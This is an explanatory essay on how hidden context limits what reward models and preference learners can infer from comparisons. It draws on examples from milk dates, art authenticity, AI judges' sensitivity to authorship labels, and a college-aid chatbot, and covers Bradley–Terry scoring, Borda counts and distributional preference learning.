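# Inferring preferences that depend on facts the object does not show

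## Value that depends on more than the object shows

Preference inference means working out what people value from their choices, ratings or comparisons. Economists infer preferences from purchases, and AI companies infer them from people's ratings of AI systems' answers. Both have difficulty when a person's reasons depend on facts the item itself does not show, such as when it was made or what the person needs it for.

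Two sealed cartons of milk sit on a shelf with their printed dates facing the wall. They are the same brand, size and price, but one is fresh and the other is a week past its date. Most shoppers would care which one they took home, even though they couldn't tell the two apart from the side they can see.

The visible features of an item, *a*, are whatever the learner (the system that infers the preferences) can observe of the item itself. The hidden context, *z*, is any fact that affects the person's judgment of the item but that the learner does not observe. The item's value to the person depends on both, so it is a function u(a, z). The two cartons have the same *a*, so their difference in value is the difference between u(a, fresh) and u(a, old). A learner that receives only *a* cannot represent this difference.

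*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this notation to analyze how chatbots learn from ratings. In that paper, *z* can be the date of the rating, the rater's identity, the standard the rater was applying, or a momentary lapse of judgment. In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a system that learns to summarize texts. Its designers assume that people's preferences between two summaries depend only on the quality of the summaries, but those preferences may depend on many other things that the system never receives.

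### The fact and the dependence

A learner can lack the fact, such as whether this carton is old. It can also lack the dependence, which is whether this person minds old milk and how much. In the notation, the fact is the value of *z*, and the dependence is how u changes with *z*.

An observer can know the fact without knowing how the preference depends on it, or the reverse. Turning the milk carton around shows the date, but not whether the shopper wants fresh milk for a toddler or sour milk for pancakes. If the shopper says, "I always take the fresher one," the observer learns how the preference depends on the date but still doesn't know the date.

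The dependence is also easy to guess wrongly. *Label date, not phrasing, drives consumer decisions to toss food*, from Ohio State News, reports an eye-tracking study in which half of the participants said they would throw milk away because of the date on the carton, without looking at the words that give the date its meaning ("Sell by", "Best if used by", "Use by"). A learner that knew the date and understood how milk spoils would have mispredicted many of these people, because they were willing to throw away good milk.

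### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference data for AI training usually consists of comparisons. A rater sees two items, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. The data set is a list of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. It also warns against treating them as ground truth, since raters work under instructions, cultural assumptions and time pressure.

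To get from picks to numbers, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a score r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Adding ten points to every item's score changes none of these probabilities. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), advises treating the model as a local approximation to a complicated process.

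In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) examined 15,001 votes between answers from 32 language models on the platform Chatbot Arena. The win rates did not add up in the way a single score per model requires, and sampling noise was unlikely to explain this. The misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins. Xing suspects that voters paid uneven attention but grants that pooling many questions and people, a form of hidden context, could produce the same pattern.

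A reward model is a neural network that developers train to output the score r. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities in the formula match the raters' picks as closely as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the AI system then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the system toward answers that score highly. People judge only a sample of answers and the reward model scores the rest, so a fact missing from the reward model's input is also missing from all of that later training.

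A natural target for a learner without *z* is expected utility, the average value of an item over the possible states of the hidden facts, weighted by their probabilities. For a carton of milk, this is the probability that the milk is fresh times the value of fresh milk, plus the probability that it is old times the value of old milk. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a learner recovers this average if it fits numerical ratings by least squares. A learner that fits comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model may not recover it, because that procedure ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that an item wins against the others.

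### Who has the fact

Suppose first that the rater knows the date on each carton and the learner does not. The rater always chooses the fresher carton, but the learner records both cartons as *a*. After a thousand rounds, with the fresher carton on the left about half the time, the learner has a thousand comparisons of *a* with *a*, and the left-hand carton has won about five hundred of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives a score difference of zero, the same result as for a rater who does not care which carton they get.

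Siththaranjan and colleagues call this partial observability. In their example, raters' preferences shift with the day of the week or the month of the year, but the model leaves out the date of each comparison.

Conversely, a shop's stock system may hold the delivery date of every carton while the rater sees only two identical fronts and guesses. The picks again split evenly, and again they don't show whether the rater minds old milk. Xing labels the two possible reasons for an even split. A comparison can be "hard because close", when the two items are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", when the difference is large but the rater does not detect it.

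In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks one item over another are η + βΔ. The Bradley–Terry model equates these log-odds with the difference in the items' scores. Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after taking in everything relevant, β is the share of that difference that affects the pick, and η is a default leaning, such as toward whichever item comes first. A Bradley–Terry learner treats βΔ as Δ, so it cannot distinguish a large difference that the rater barely notices from a small one that the rater notices fully.

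As the rater's attention β weakens, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to 1/β². Suppose the true gap is 1, there is no default leaning, and a developer wants at most a 5 percent chance of naming the wrong item as the better one. Xing's lower bound is then 324 comparisons when β is 0.1 and 32,400 when β is 0.01. When β is zero, as it is for a date the rater cannot see, no number of comparisons is enough.

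Finally, both the rater and the learner may lack the date, as when the rater judges the cartons from a photograph of the shelf. The rater may still have a firm rule about freshness and could state it if asked, but someone would have to get the date from the carton.

The dates affected a pick only when the rater read them, so only that case is hidden context in the strict sense. The letter *z* also stands for the missing fact in the other cases. The learner's records contain the same even split in every case, but the repairs differ. In one case the learner needs the date, in another the rater needs it, and in the photograph's case someone must go and look.

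### Basic and non-basic judgments

A distinction from moral philosophy suggests that milk is closer to a normal case than a special one. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew the distinction in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), and the philosopher Hilary Putnam discusses it at length in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). A value judgment is basic for a person if no conceivable change in their factual beliefs would lead them to revise it, and non-basic otherwise.

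Sen's example of a non-basic judgment is that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. The judgment is non-basic if the speaker would take it back in a case where the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. A person who can imagine no factual situation that would justify killing a human being holds a basic judgment against killing. Someone with only basic judgments would need no facts to answer any moral question they could answer at all. Sen remarked that such people seem to be rare.

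Non-basic judgments often depend on other judgments. A person may hold that the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output because they believe such growth causes inflation. If someone refutes that economic theory, the person falls back on the judgment that the government should not cause inflation, which may depend on factual assumptions of its own. The carton example has the same structure. "Take the left one" depends on "take the fresher one" plus a belief about the dates, and "take the fresher one" may depend on a wish to avoid illness plus a belief about old milk. The comparison records only "take the left one", but the learner needs to know that this choice depends on which carton is fresher.

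Sen thought that nobody can establish that a judgment is basic. The person's own word is not conclusive, because nobody has considered every alternative set of facts. Working through hypothetical cases can expose a reversal but can never rule one out. A single reversal therefore proves to a learner that some fact matters, but even a thousand stable answers do not prove that the list of relevant facts is complete.

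Sen also distinguished revising a judgment from overriding it. Someone can still think one item is nicer than another but choose the second because the first costs too much. A comparison between the two items looks the same whether the person has revised the judgment or overridden it.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to AI training. They argue that "many, perhaps most" of the comparisons developers give raters call for non-basic judgments. The better answer may depend on the user's education for a technical question, on whether the user is a doctor for a medical question, and on where the user lives for a question about etiquette. A rater can learn little about the user from a written question and has to imagine one, and two raters may imagine different people.

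Pitis and colleagues connect this to the low agreement between raters, which can fall to about 65 percent on a choice between two answers, where coin flips would give 50. The figure is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, since careless or tired raters disagree too. The examples are stronger evidence because in each, one ordinary fact about the user can reverse the preference, and the question need not mention that fact.

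### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem when *z* is unrecorded, because the reward model computes its score from *a* alone. It must give two items with the same *a* the same score, and so it predicts an even split between them. A larger network does not change this. Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed unlimited data and let the learner choose any possible score function, and the learned score still depended only on *a*. In their formula one *z* applies to a whole comparison, whereas each carton has its own date, but neither kind of *z* enters the score.

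*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of a more general version. If two possible worlds generate exactly the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that works from the records behaves identically in both. Its chances of acting correctly in the two worlds therefore sum to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. In the carton example, the worlds differ in whether the rater cares about freshness, and checking the date is worth the effort only if the rater does.

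Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much anonymous picks leave open. A 50–50 split could come from raters who each answer at random, from two equal groups with stable, opposing preferences, or from raters who have no preference but must choose something. Collecting more anonymous picks makes the 50 percent estimate more precise but does not help distinguish these explanations.

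Asking the same rater the same question twice can distinguish stable camps from random answers. When the camps are stable, two different raters disagree half the time, but a rater never disagrees with their own earlier answer. Raters who answer at random disagree with themselves as often as with each other. An option to abstain identifies the people who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data built to match their theory. Even there, repeated answers show that the split has a stable cause but don't identify the cause, which could be taste, income or a date on a carton.

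Response time is another source of information. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were tied and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time might therefore help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the rater could not resolve. However, the task tested eyesight, and a rater's response time cannot reflect a difference in dates that the rater cannot see.

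More ordinary data helps when some visible feature varies with *z*. If the shop puts a discount sticker on old milk, the learner can learn that people avoid milk with the sticker. But it has learned about stickers rather than the milk's age, so its predictions will fail in a shop that uses stickers for promotions.

The missing fact can also bias the scores. Doctors and patients ask different questions and want different answers, so being a doctor affects both which questions enter the data and how the person judges the answers. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) lists the absence of unobserved confounders among the assumptions that would let a learner draw causal conclusions from observed choices, and questions whether ordinary preference data satisfies them. Where the confounder is a fact about the user, the paper proposes adjusting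 for it, which is possible only if that fact was recorded.

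## An original painting and its exact copy

People pay for a painting's history even though it may predict nothing about how the painting will ever look, whereas the date on a milk carton predicts how the milk will taste. In *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (2012), Jarrett gives the example of *The Disciples at Emmaus*, which sold for £1.8 million in 1937 as a Vermeer. Its value collapsed overnight when it emerged that the forger Van Meegeren had painted it, although the canvas itself had not changed.

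The hidden context *z* here is the painting's provenance, or its history, including who made it, how, and from what. Provenance clearly affects what people choose, but it is less clear how a learner should treat this effect. A buyer may want a painting with a certain history, or a famous name may have made an ordinary picture look better than it is.

### Five experiments on duplicates

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two explanations for why people value an original above an identical duplicate. The first, performance, is that people value a painting as the result of a creative act, and a copyist has not performed the same act. The second, contagion, is that people believe an object takes on a special quality from a person who touches it. In five experiments, participants read hypothetical scenarios in which someone duplicated an object.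 Newman and Bloom varied the kind of object and how the original and the duplicate came about.

In an experiment that Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same scene. Half read that two artists had painted the scene independently, and half read that one artist had copied the other's painting. People who read the first story gave the two paintings similar values. People who read the second gave the copy an especially low value and the earlier painting an especially high one.

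Both groups judged the same pair of pictures, so no score computed from the pictures alone could match both sets of answers. Everyone also read that only one of each painting existed, so the copy was as scarce as the original. Each artist had touched their own canvas in both stories, so contagion does not easily explain the result either, which leaves performance as the remaining explanation.

Other experiments in the series supported contagion. *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) reports that participants valued an authorized reproduction by the artist's assistant substantially less than one by the artist, although neither was the original creative act. In the final experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either by hand or with a process that relied on machinery. Participants valued the hands-on sculpture much more than the machine-made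 one, but the difference was far smaller for furniture. The scenarios held total effort constant, so participants were not simply rewarding hard work. The effect of touch was also much larger when there was one sculpture than when there were 100.

These answers were estimates of value in imaginary cases, and people who estimate what a painting is worth may only be guessing what others would pay. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) raised this problem in *The Vanity of Small Differences* and asked about artistic quality instead. They surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries and 199 people online. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer, and computer-operated looms in Belgium had woven eight copies of each.

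People who felt that the tapestries contained Perry's "true essence" rated them higher, with similar estimated effects in the museum (0.24) and online (0.23). People who thought of the tapestries as unique also rated them higher online (0.41), but in the museum the effect (0.08) was too small to distinguish from zero. Liao and colleagues tried to shift these beliefs by telling half of the participants about the looms and the copies in advance, but this made little difference. The results are therefore correlations, and admiration for a tapestry could have led people to sense the artist in it.

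### Sculptures, tools and relics

Newman later compared art with ordinary objects in work with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith. According to The New York Times' *Giving Meaning to 'Art'*, participants read about a molded object that someone destroyed and then remade. Some read that it was a sculpture and others that it was a tool. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* reports that participants were less likely to see the new object as a continuation of the old one if it was art, though they were more likely to do so if the original artist made the duplicate. The category of an object therefore affects how much its history matters to people. A learner that knows how much a person cares about who made a sculpture can't assume that the person cares as much about who made a hammer.

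An ordinary object can still become valuable because of who owned it. Newman and Bloom studied auctions of John F. Kennedy's and Marilyn Monroe's belongings and found that an item's price was related to how much people thought the celebrity had used or touched it. This is stronger evidence than the imaginary cases because the bidders were spending money, although some may have been thinking of resale. Contact can also lower an object's value. Newman cites research in which people said they would not wear a sweater that Adolf Hitler had touched.

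Researchers disagree about which part of an object's history matters. *The Mind in the Object* proposes that people value symbolic objects as human expression in material form, and reports effects that touch, scarcity and creative performance could not explain. The disagreement affects what a learner has to record. *z* has to include who had the idea and whether anyone copied it if performance matters, and whose hands did the work if touch matters. In the second case, the artist's name alone is not enough, because an assistant may have done the work.

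### Valuing a thing for its own sake because of its history

A traditional view in philosophy, which goes back to G. E. Moore, holds that only a thing's internal properties can give anyone a reason to value it as more than a means. An exact copy has the same internal properties as the original, so on this view there is reason to prefer the original only as a means to something else, such as profit or status.

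Christine Korsgaard challenged this view in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). She separated two contrasts that philosophers had often merged. A thing can be valuable as an end (final value) or as a means (instrumental value). Separately, its value can come from the thing itself (intrinsic value) or from elsewhere (extrinsic value). In one of her examples, people who want a mink coat would not exchange it for a plastic parka that keeps them warmer, so they value it as more than a means. But nobody would care about coats if people did not get cold, so the coat's value also depends on something outside it.

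Shelly Kagan, quoted in Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that the pen's history gives it value as an end even though it is no longer used, and that destroying it would therefore make the world worse.

In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen defended a similar claim about a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. They first pointed out that even if an object has value because someone desires it, that value can still depend only on the object's own features, as when someone likes a vase for its color. The dress is different because people value it for having belonged to Diana, which is a relation to someone else.

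An obvious objection is that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without making it merely a means of satisfying that wish. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which people may value even if they could never visit it.

Another objection is that the value belongs to a fact, such as the fact that Diana's dress exists. The dress's history is then part of the thing that has value, so the example doesn't contradict Moore's view. In the notation of the milk example, this redefines the item as the pair (a, z). The objection has some appeal because preferences seem to be about states of affairs. For example, someone who prefers an apple to an orange prefers having or eating the apple.

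Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards. If it is good that the wilderness exists, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can identify which fact about the dress is the valuable one. It could be that the dress exists, that it still exists, or that nobody has deliberately destroyed it. The philosopher Ingmar Persson suggested to them that it is the fact that the dress belonged to Diana, but they found it strange to value that fact. People also respond to valuable things by cherishing and protecting the things themselves, not only by preferring some state of affairs.

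Tucker argues that the dress is valuable because of Diana's life and actions, since its value would be different if she had been a villain. Tucker concludes that the dress has sentimental value rather than final value, because final value cannot depend on the value of something else in this way. Sentimental value is real and need not be instrumental, but it is always value for a particular person. Tucker admits that the argument does not clearly apply to the wilderness, since no other valuable thing seems to explain its value. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds the question of whether a memento is itself the ultimate concern or contributes value to something larger.

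A learner can take the owner of such a dress seriously without settling this debate. Tucker denies that the dress is good from an impartial point of view, but accepts that people who admire Diana value it as more than a means. The debate does matter for working out what could replace the dress. A collector who values a connection to Diana might be just as happy with one of her gloves, while a collector who cherishes this particular dress would not accept the glove as a replacement. A learner cannot distinguish these attitudes from choices between the dress and a copy, because both collectors would choose the dress.

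### AI judges and a change of label

AI models now often score writing in place of people, which makes it easy to run the same comparison many times with different labels. In *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026, first posted in 2025), Haverals and Martin used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models picked the passage that better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney.

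Some judges saw no authorship labels, some saw the true labels, and some saw swapped labels. In a second study, 14 AI models compared passages written by all 14 models with Queneau's. The table shows how often judges picked the AI-written passage.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Difference, true to swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
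| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The effect was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the 13 models on Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions. Each model's effect was larger than the human one, ranging from 0.40 to 1.50. The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so fame could have influenced the results. Haverals and Martin therefore retested the models with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and with a label that credited "an award-winning AI", and found effects of similar size. They did not retest people, so Queneau's name may account for some of the human effect.

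In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the model's choice in 32.5 percent of 5,846 paired judgments. The reasons the models gave often switched to favor the other passage too. When a model discussed rule-following under both sets of labels, its argument switched 30 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for arguments about clarity.

One exercise banned the letter "e". The translation of Queneau's version obeyed the rule, while GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were true and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped. One model praised the rule-breaking text for leaving out the letter. People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31), though these numbers are small. Haverals and Martin caution that the models wrote their reasons after choosing, so the reasons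 may not reveal how they chose.

Labels do not always shift marks in the same direction. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) gave three recent models four of Popov's own unpublished texts and asked them to mark the writing quality out of ten. Only the filename varied, and it was either neutral or named Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the source. Each model marked every combination of text and filename 152 times, for 10,944 marks in all.

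On average, GPT-6.1 Sol marked texts 0.09 points lower under an AI label than under a neutral name or "Sergey", and Gemini 4 Argon marked them 0.20 lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked them 0.12 higher. The effects on some individual texts were larger. Sonnet marked an economics answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival model's, but marked a book extract 0.56 points lower. Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" for the economics answer and 0.35 less for the book extract, so its average marks for the two names differed little across the texts.

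Four texts are very few, so Popov repeated the test on 90 texts by AI models. This time all three judges gave texts lower marks under AI labels than under human names, by 0.11 to 0.13 points. Popov then estimated how much of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts. It was about 63 percent for Sol and Argon but only 18 percent for Sonnet. The rest depended on the particular text.

In a small extra check, the effect of Claude's name depended on how Sonnet received the filename. When the filename was in the prompt, Claude's name raised Sonnet's mark for the economics answer from 3.56 to 4.25, but when Sonnet opened the answer as an uploaded file, the same name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49.

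Popov's effects are mostly much smaller than Haverals and Martin's. A difference in design could explain some of the gap. Haverals and Martin put a human label and an AI label side by side and forced a choice, so a slight bias could decide a close comparison. Popov's judges scored one text at a time.

### A preference to respect or a bias to correct

Suppose two collectors, Ana and Ben, choose between pairs of pictures labeled "original" and "copy". Ana cares about history, and an original is worth two points more to her than an identical copy. Ben cares only about how pictures look, but the word "original" makes a picture look two points better to him. If the pictures are otherwise equal, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each collector will pick the one labeled "original" 88 percent of the time. If the copy is visibly better by one point, the figure falls to 73 percent for both. Swapping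 the labels doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben either, because both follow the label.

In Xing's formula, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ. Ana's two points are part of Δ, the real difference in value to her, while Ben's are part of η, a leaning unrelated to what he values. With β set to 1, the choices reveal only the sum, so a reward model that learned from them would give Ana and Ben the same scores.

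However, Ana and Ben need opposite kinds of help. Ana needs true labels, and a false one leaves her with something she did not want, even if she never finds out. If a system hid the labels to protect her from bias, it would remove the fact she chooses by. Ben would do better with no labels, and a system that showed them because it respected his choices would leave him with pictures he likes less.

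Some writers suspect that most collectors are closer to Ben. The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market's norm of authenticity is often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction its participants have agreed on. In *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability* (2012), Matthes discusses a study that scanned people's brains as they looked at real and fake Rembrandts. Their brains showed a characteristic response when researchers called a painting authentic, whether or not it was.

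The scans do not settle the matter, since Ana would respond in the same way. Nobody can see authorship, so anyone who cares about it has to rely on what others say. Contagion raises a harder problem. If Ana wants the original because she thinks the artist's essence is in the paint, her preference rests on a doubtful factual belief. In Sen's terms the preference is non-basic, and she might give it up if she stopped believing this. But she might still want the canvas the artist worked on. Liao and colleagues cite the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who argues that caring about the genuine thing is defensible even if the feeling behind it resembles magical thinking.

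A blind comparison, in which people choose without labels, hides the fact that Ana cares about, so her failure to pick the original blind is not evidence against her preference. The artist Banksy in effect ran such a test in New York, where a street vendor sold Banksy canvases to people who did not know who had made them. Two sold for $30 each, although each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market, according to Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy*. Almost all of the market price therefore depended on knowing the maker. But the sale could not show whether buyers who do know the maker love the work's history, expect to resell it, or see a better picture because of the name.

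Blind tests become informative in combination with other evidence. The table gives the pattern to expect from four kinds of people who choose originals.

| Why the person chooses originals | After accepting that the two look identical | If they could never resell | In blind comparisons over many pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They value the history itself | Still choose the original | Still choose the original | Either result is possible |
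| They use the history as a clue to how good the picture looks, and the clue is reliable | Lose interest in the label | Still choose the original | Originals win more often |
| They expect to sell at a profit | Still choose the original | Lose interest in the label | Either result is possible |
| The label makes the picture look better to them | Lose interest in the label | Still choose the original | Originals have no advantage |

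People can have several of these motives at once. A change of mind after reflection is not always an improvement. Someone who has just failed to tell two paintings apart may feel foolish and disown a preference they really have. It helps to repeat the question once the embarrassment has passed.

The reasons a person gives are also evidence, and swapping the labels can test them. Suppose a buyer says, "I want it because Vermeer painted it." If the buyer learns that Vermeer painted the other picture, the choice should change while the reason stays the same. But if the buyer praises the freer brushwork of whichever picture has Vermeer's name on it, the brushwork is not what drives the choice. The AI models in Haverals and Martin's study fit this second pattern when their arguments about rules and vocabulary moved with the human label from one text to the other.

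Whether it is a bias to favor a work because of who made it also depends on what the judge was asked. Haverals and Martin asked which passage better matched a style. Authorship could be at most a clue to that, and it was a poor one in their material, since people who weren't told who wrote the passages chose the AI's slightly more often. The exercise without the letter "e" is the clearest case of bias because anyone can check the answer by counting the e's. The same judges might reasonably have preferred Queneau's passages if asked which ones they would like to own in manuscript.

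An AI judge also judges on behalf of other people, so a consistent preference for human authors would not be enough to justify its marks. The people who rely on it would have to share that preference and want it to affect the marks. Even if the whole 13.7-point difference among people were a preference to respect, the models' 34.3-point difference would overstate it by about 20 points.

Subtracting an average label effect would not fix Popov's judges either. For Sonnet, it would leave more than 80 percent of the label-related variation, because most of the label's effect differed from text to text. Popov suggests scrambling such identifying information before the judge sees the document. That makes sense for a journal that wants to grade prose quality, but a system that buys manuscripts for a collector needs the author's name and some assurance that the name is correct.

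## The college-aid notice: what a reward model learns when context is missing

A company that builds a chatbot usually trains one reward model on many people's choices and applies it to everyone. If the reward model lacks a fact about those people, a small group with a lot at stake can lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, and some of the comparisons concern the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves most students a moment's reading, but low-income students lose advice they rely on to work out how to afford college.

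The hidden context *z* here is the student's family income. Suppose 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of value when they see a notice about the grant, 20 percent gain 20 units, and the content that would replace it is worth 0 to everyone. The expected utility of the notice is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, so students are better off with it on average. But the notice wins only 20 percent of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model converts that win rate to a score difference of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and training steers the chatbot away from the notice.

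The score difference does not depend on the gain of 20, and would be the same if the notice were worth 2 units or 2,000 to a low-income student. The fitted model also wrongly treats the students as one kind of person who mildly dislikes the notice and picks it one time in five through noise, although every student in the example picked what was better for them.

### From win rates to a ranking

An item's Borda count is its average chance of winning against an item drawn from the whole set, with an even chance if the draw is the item itself. The notice has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, and the other content has (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that a Bradley–Terry learner ranks items by Borda count (Theorem 3.1).

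This is because training adjusts the scores until each item's total predicted wins across all opponents match its actual wins. An item with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. It still holds if developers add a penalty for large scores, as they sometimes do to keep the fit stable.

With two items, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three or more it can go against both the majority and expected utility, as this example from the paper shows:

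| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A majority of 60 percent prefers A to B, and A has more than twice B's expected utility. But B beats C 90 percent of the time, while A beats C only 60 percent of the time, so B ranks first overall. If the developers had left C out of the data, A would have ranked first.

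Raters who understood this could exploit it. The 60 percent who like A best also prefer B to C. If some of them, making up a little over a tenth of all raters, falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall below A's and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known the Borda count is vulnerable to this kind of misreporting, and that reward models trained on comparisons are therefore vulnerable too.

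One merit of the Borda count is that it never ranks an option highest if every rater prefers the same alternative. If every rater prefers A to B, then A beats each other item at least as often as B does, and A also beats B, so A has the higher count. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be shared out, warns that the count can rank a dominated option highest, which is wrong if "dominated" means that everyone prefers the same alternative.

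### What comparisons cannot reveal

The Borda ranking and the expected-utility ranking sometimes agree. Each person's value for an item is the item's average value plus a deviation that depends on *z*. By Theorem 3.2, the two rankings match if the deviations are independent across items, have the same distribution for every item, and meet a mild technical condition that normal and uniform deviations satisfy. For example, a rater's passing moods might add the same kind of random noise to every answer, which would make some comparisons wrong without favoring any particular item.

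The aid notice does not meet this condition. Its average value is 3.2, so the deviation is −4.2 for a high-income student and +16.8 for a low-income one. The other content has no deviation.

No method can always recover the expected-utility ranking from pairwise comparisons, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4). The proof uses two items, one of which is always worth 0. In one world, the other item is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In a second world, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. The comparisons split evenly in both worlds, so a learner must give the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one.

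The aid example works the same way. The notice has an expected utility of +3.2 if low-income students gain 20 and −0.4 if they gain 2, with the sign changing at a gain of 4. But the notice wins 20 percent of the comparisons however much those students gain.

Skipping the reward model does not help. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count when people's preferences differ. Finding the policy with the best average reward requires more information about the raters, though the same paper reports that even minimal information can bring a real improvement.

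Numerical ratings would supply the missing information in the aid example, since the students' ratings would average 3.2. But this assumes that a rating of 20 means the same thing from every student. A student who gives everything extreme ratings would count for more than one who uses the middle of the scale.

### Percentiles in place of amounts

Proposition 3.5 gives another way to understand the Borda count:

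BC(a) = the average over *z* of F_z(u(a, z)).

Here F_z converts a value into a percentile, which is the share of items that a person with context *z* values less, counting ties as half. Expected utility averages the values, whereas the Borda count averages their percentiles. In a set of two items, a person's favorite is at the 75th percentile and the other is at the 25th. The notice therefore gets 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35, as before.

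Percentiles compress extreme values. If a person's values for many items follow a bell curve, an item one standard deviation above the average ranks 34 percentage points higher than an average item. The next standard deviation adds 14 points, and the one after that only 2. A student who needs the grant to afford college can therefore raise the notice's count only slightly more than a student who finds the notice mildly useful. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

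A system should not necessarily give extreme preferences their full weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous." Suppose a message about a political cause in every answer is worth 1,000 units of utility to each of the 1 percent of users who care intensely about it, while everyone else loses 5. The message's expected utility is 10 − 4.95 = 5.05, so a system that maximized expected utility would include it. Its Borda count against an ordinary answer is only about 0.26. Using percentiles therefore protects the other 99 percent here, through the same mechanism that fails the low-income students.

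Expected utility is also easy to manipulate if people report their own values, because anyone can claim a gain of 1,000. The argument for the aid notice is stronger than the one for the political message because it does not rest only on how strongly people feel. Somebody can check whether a student qualifies for the grant and how much it would provide. The comparisons and the students' reports of how strongly they feel do not include that check.

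### A distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning (DPL), a method for detecting when context is missing. In DPL, the reward model gives each item a probability distribution over possible values instead of a single score. The spread represents how much the item's value changes with the hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as the data set grows.

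They tried two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each item a normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If a rater preferred item a to item b, the training loss is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a value drawn for a is higher than a value drawn for b. Training lowers the loss by making the observed picks more probable. When raters keep disagreeing about an item, the model can account for this by widening the item's distribution.

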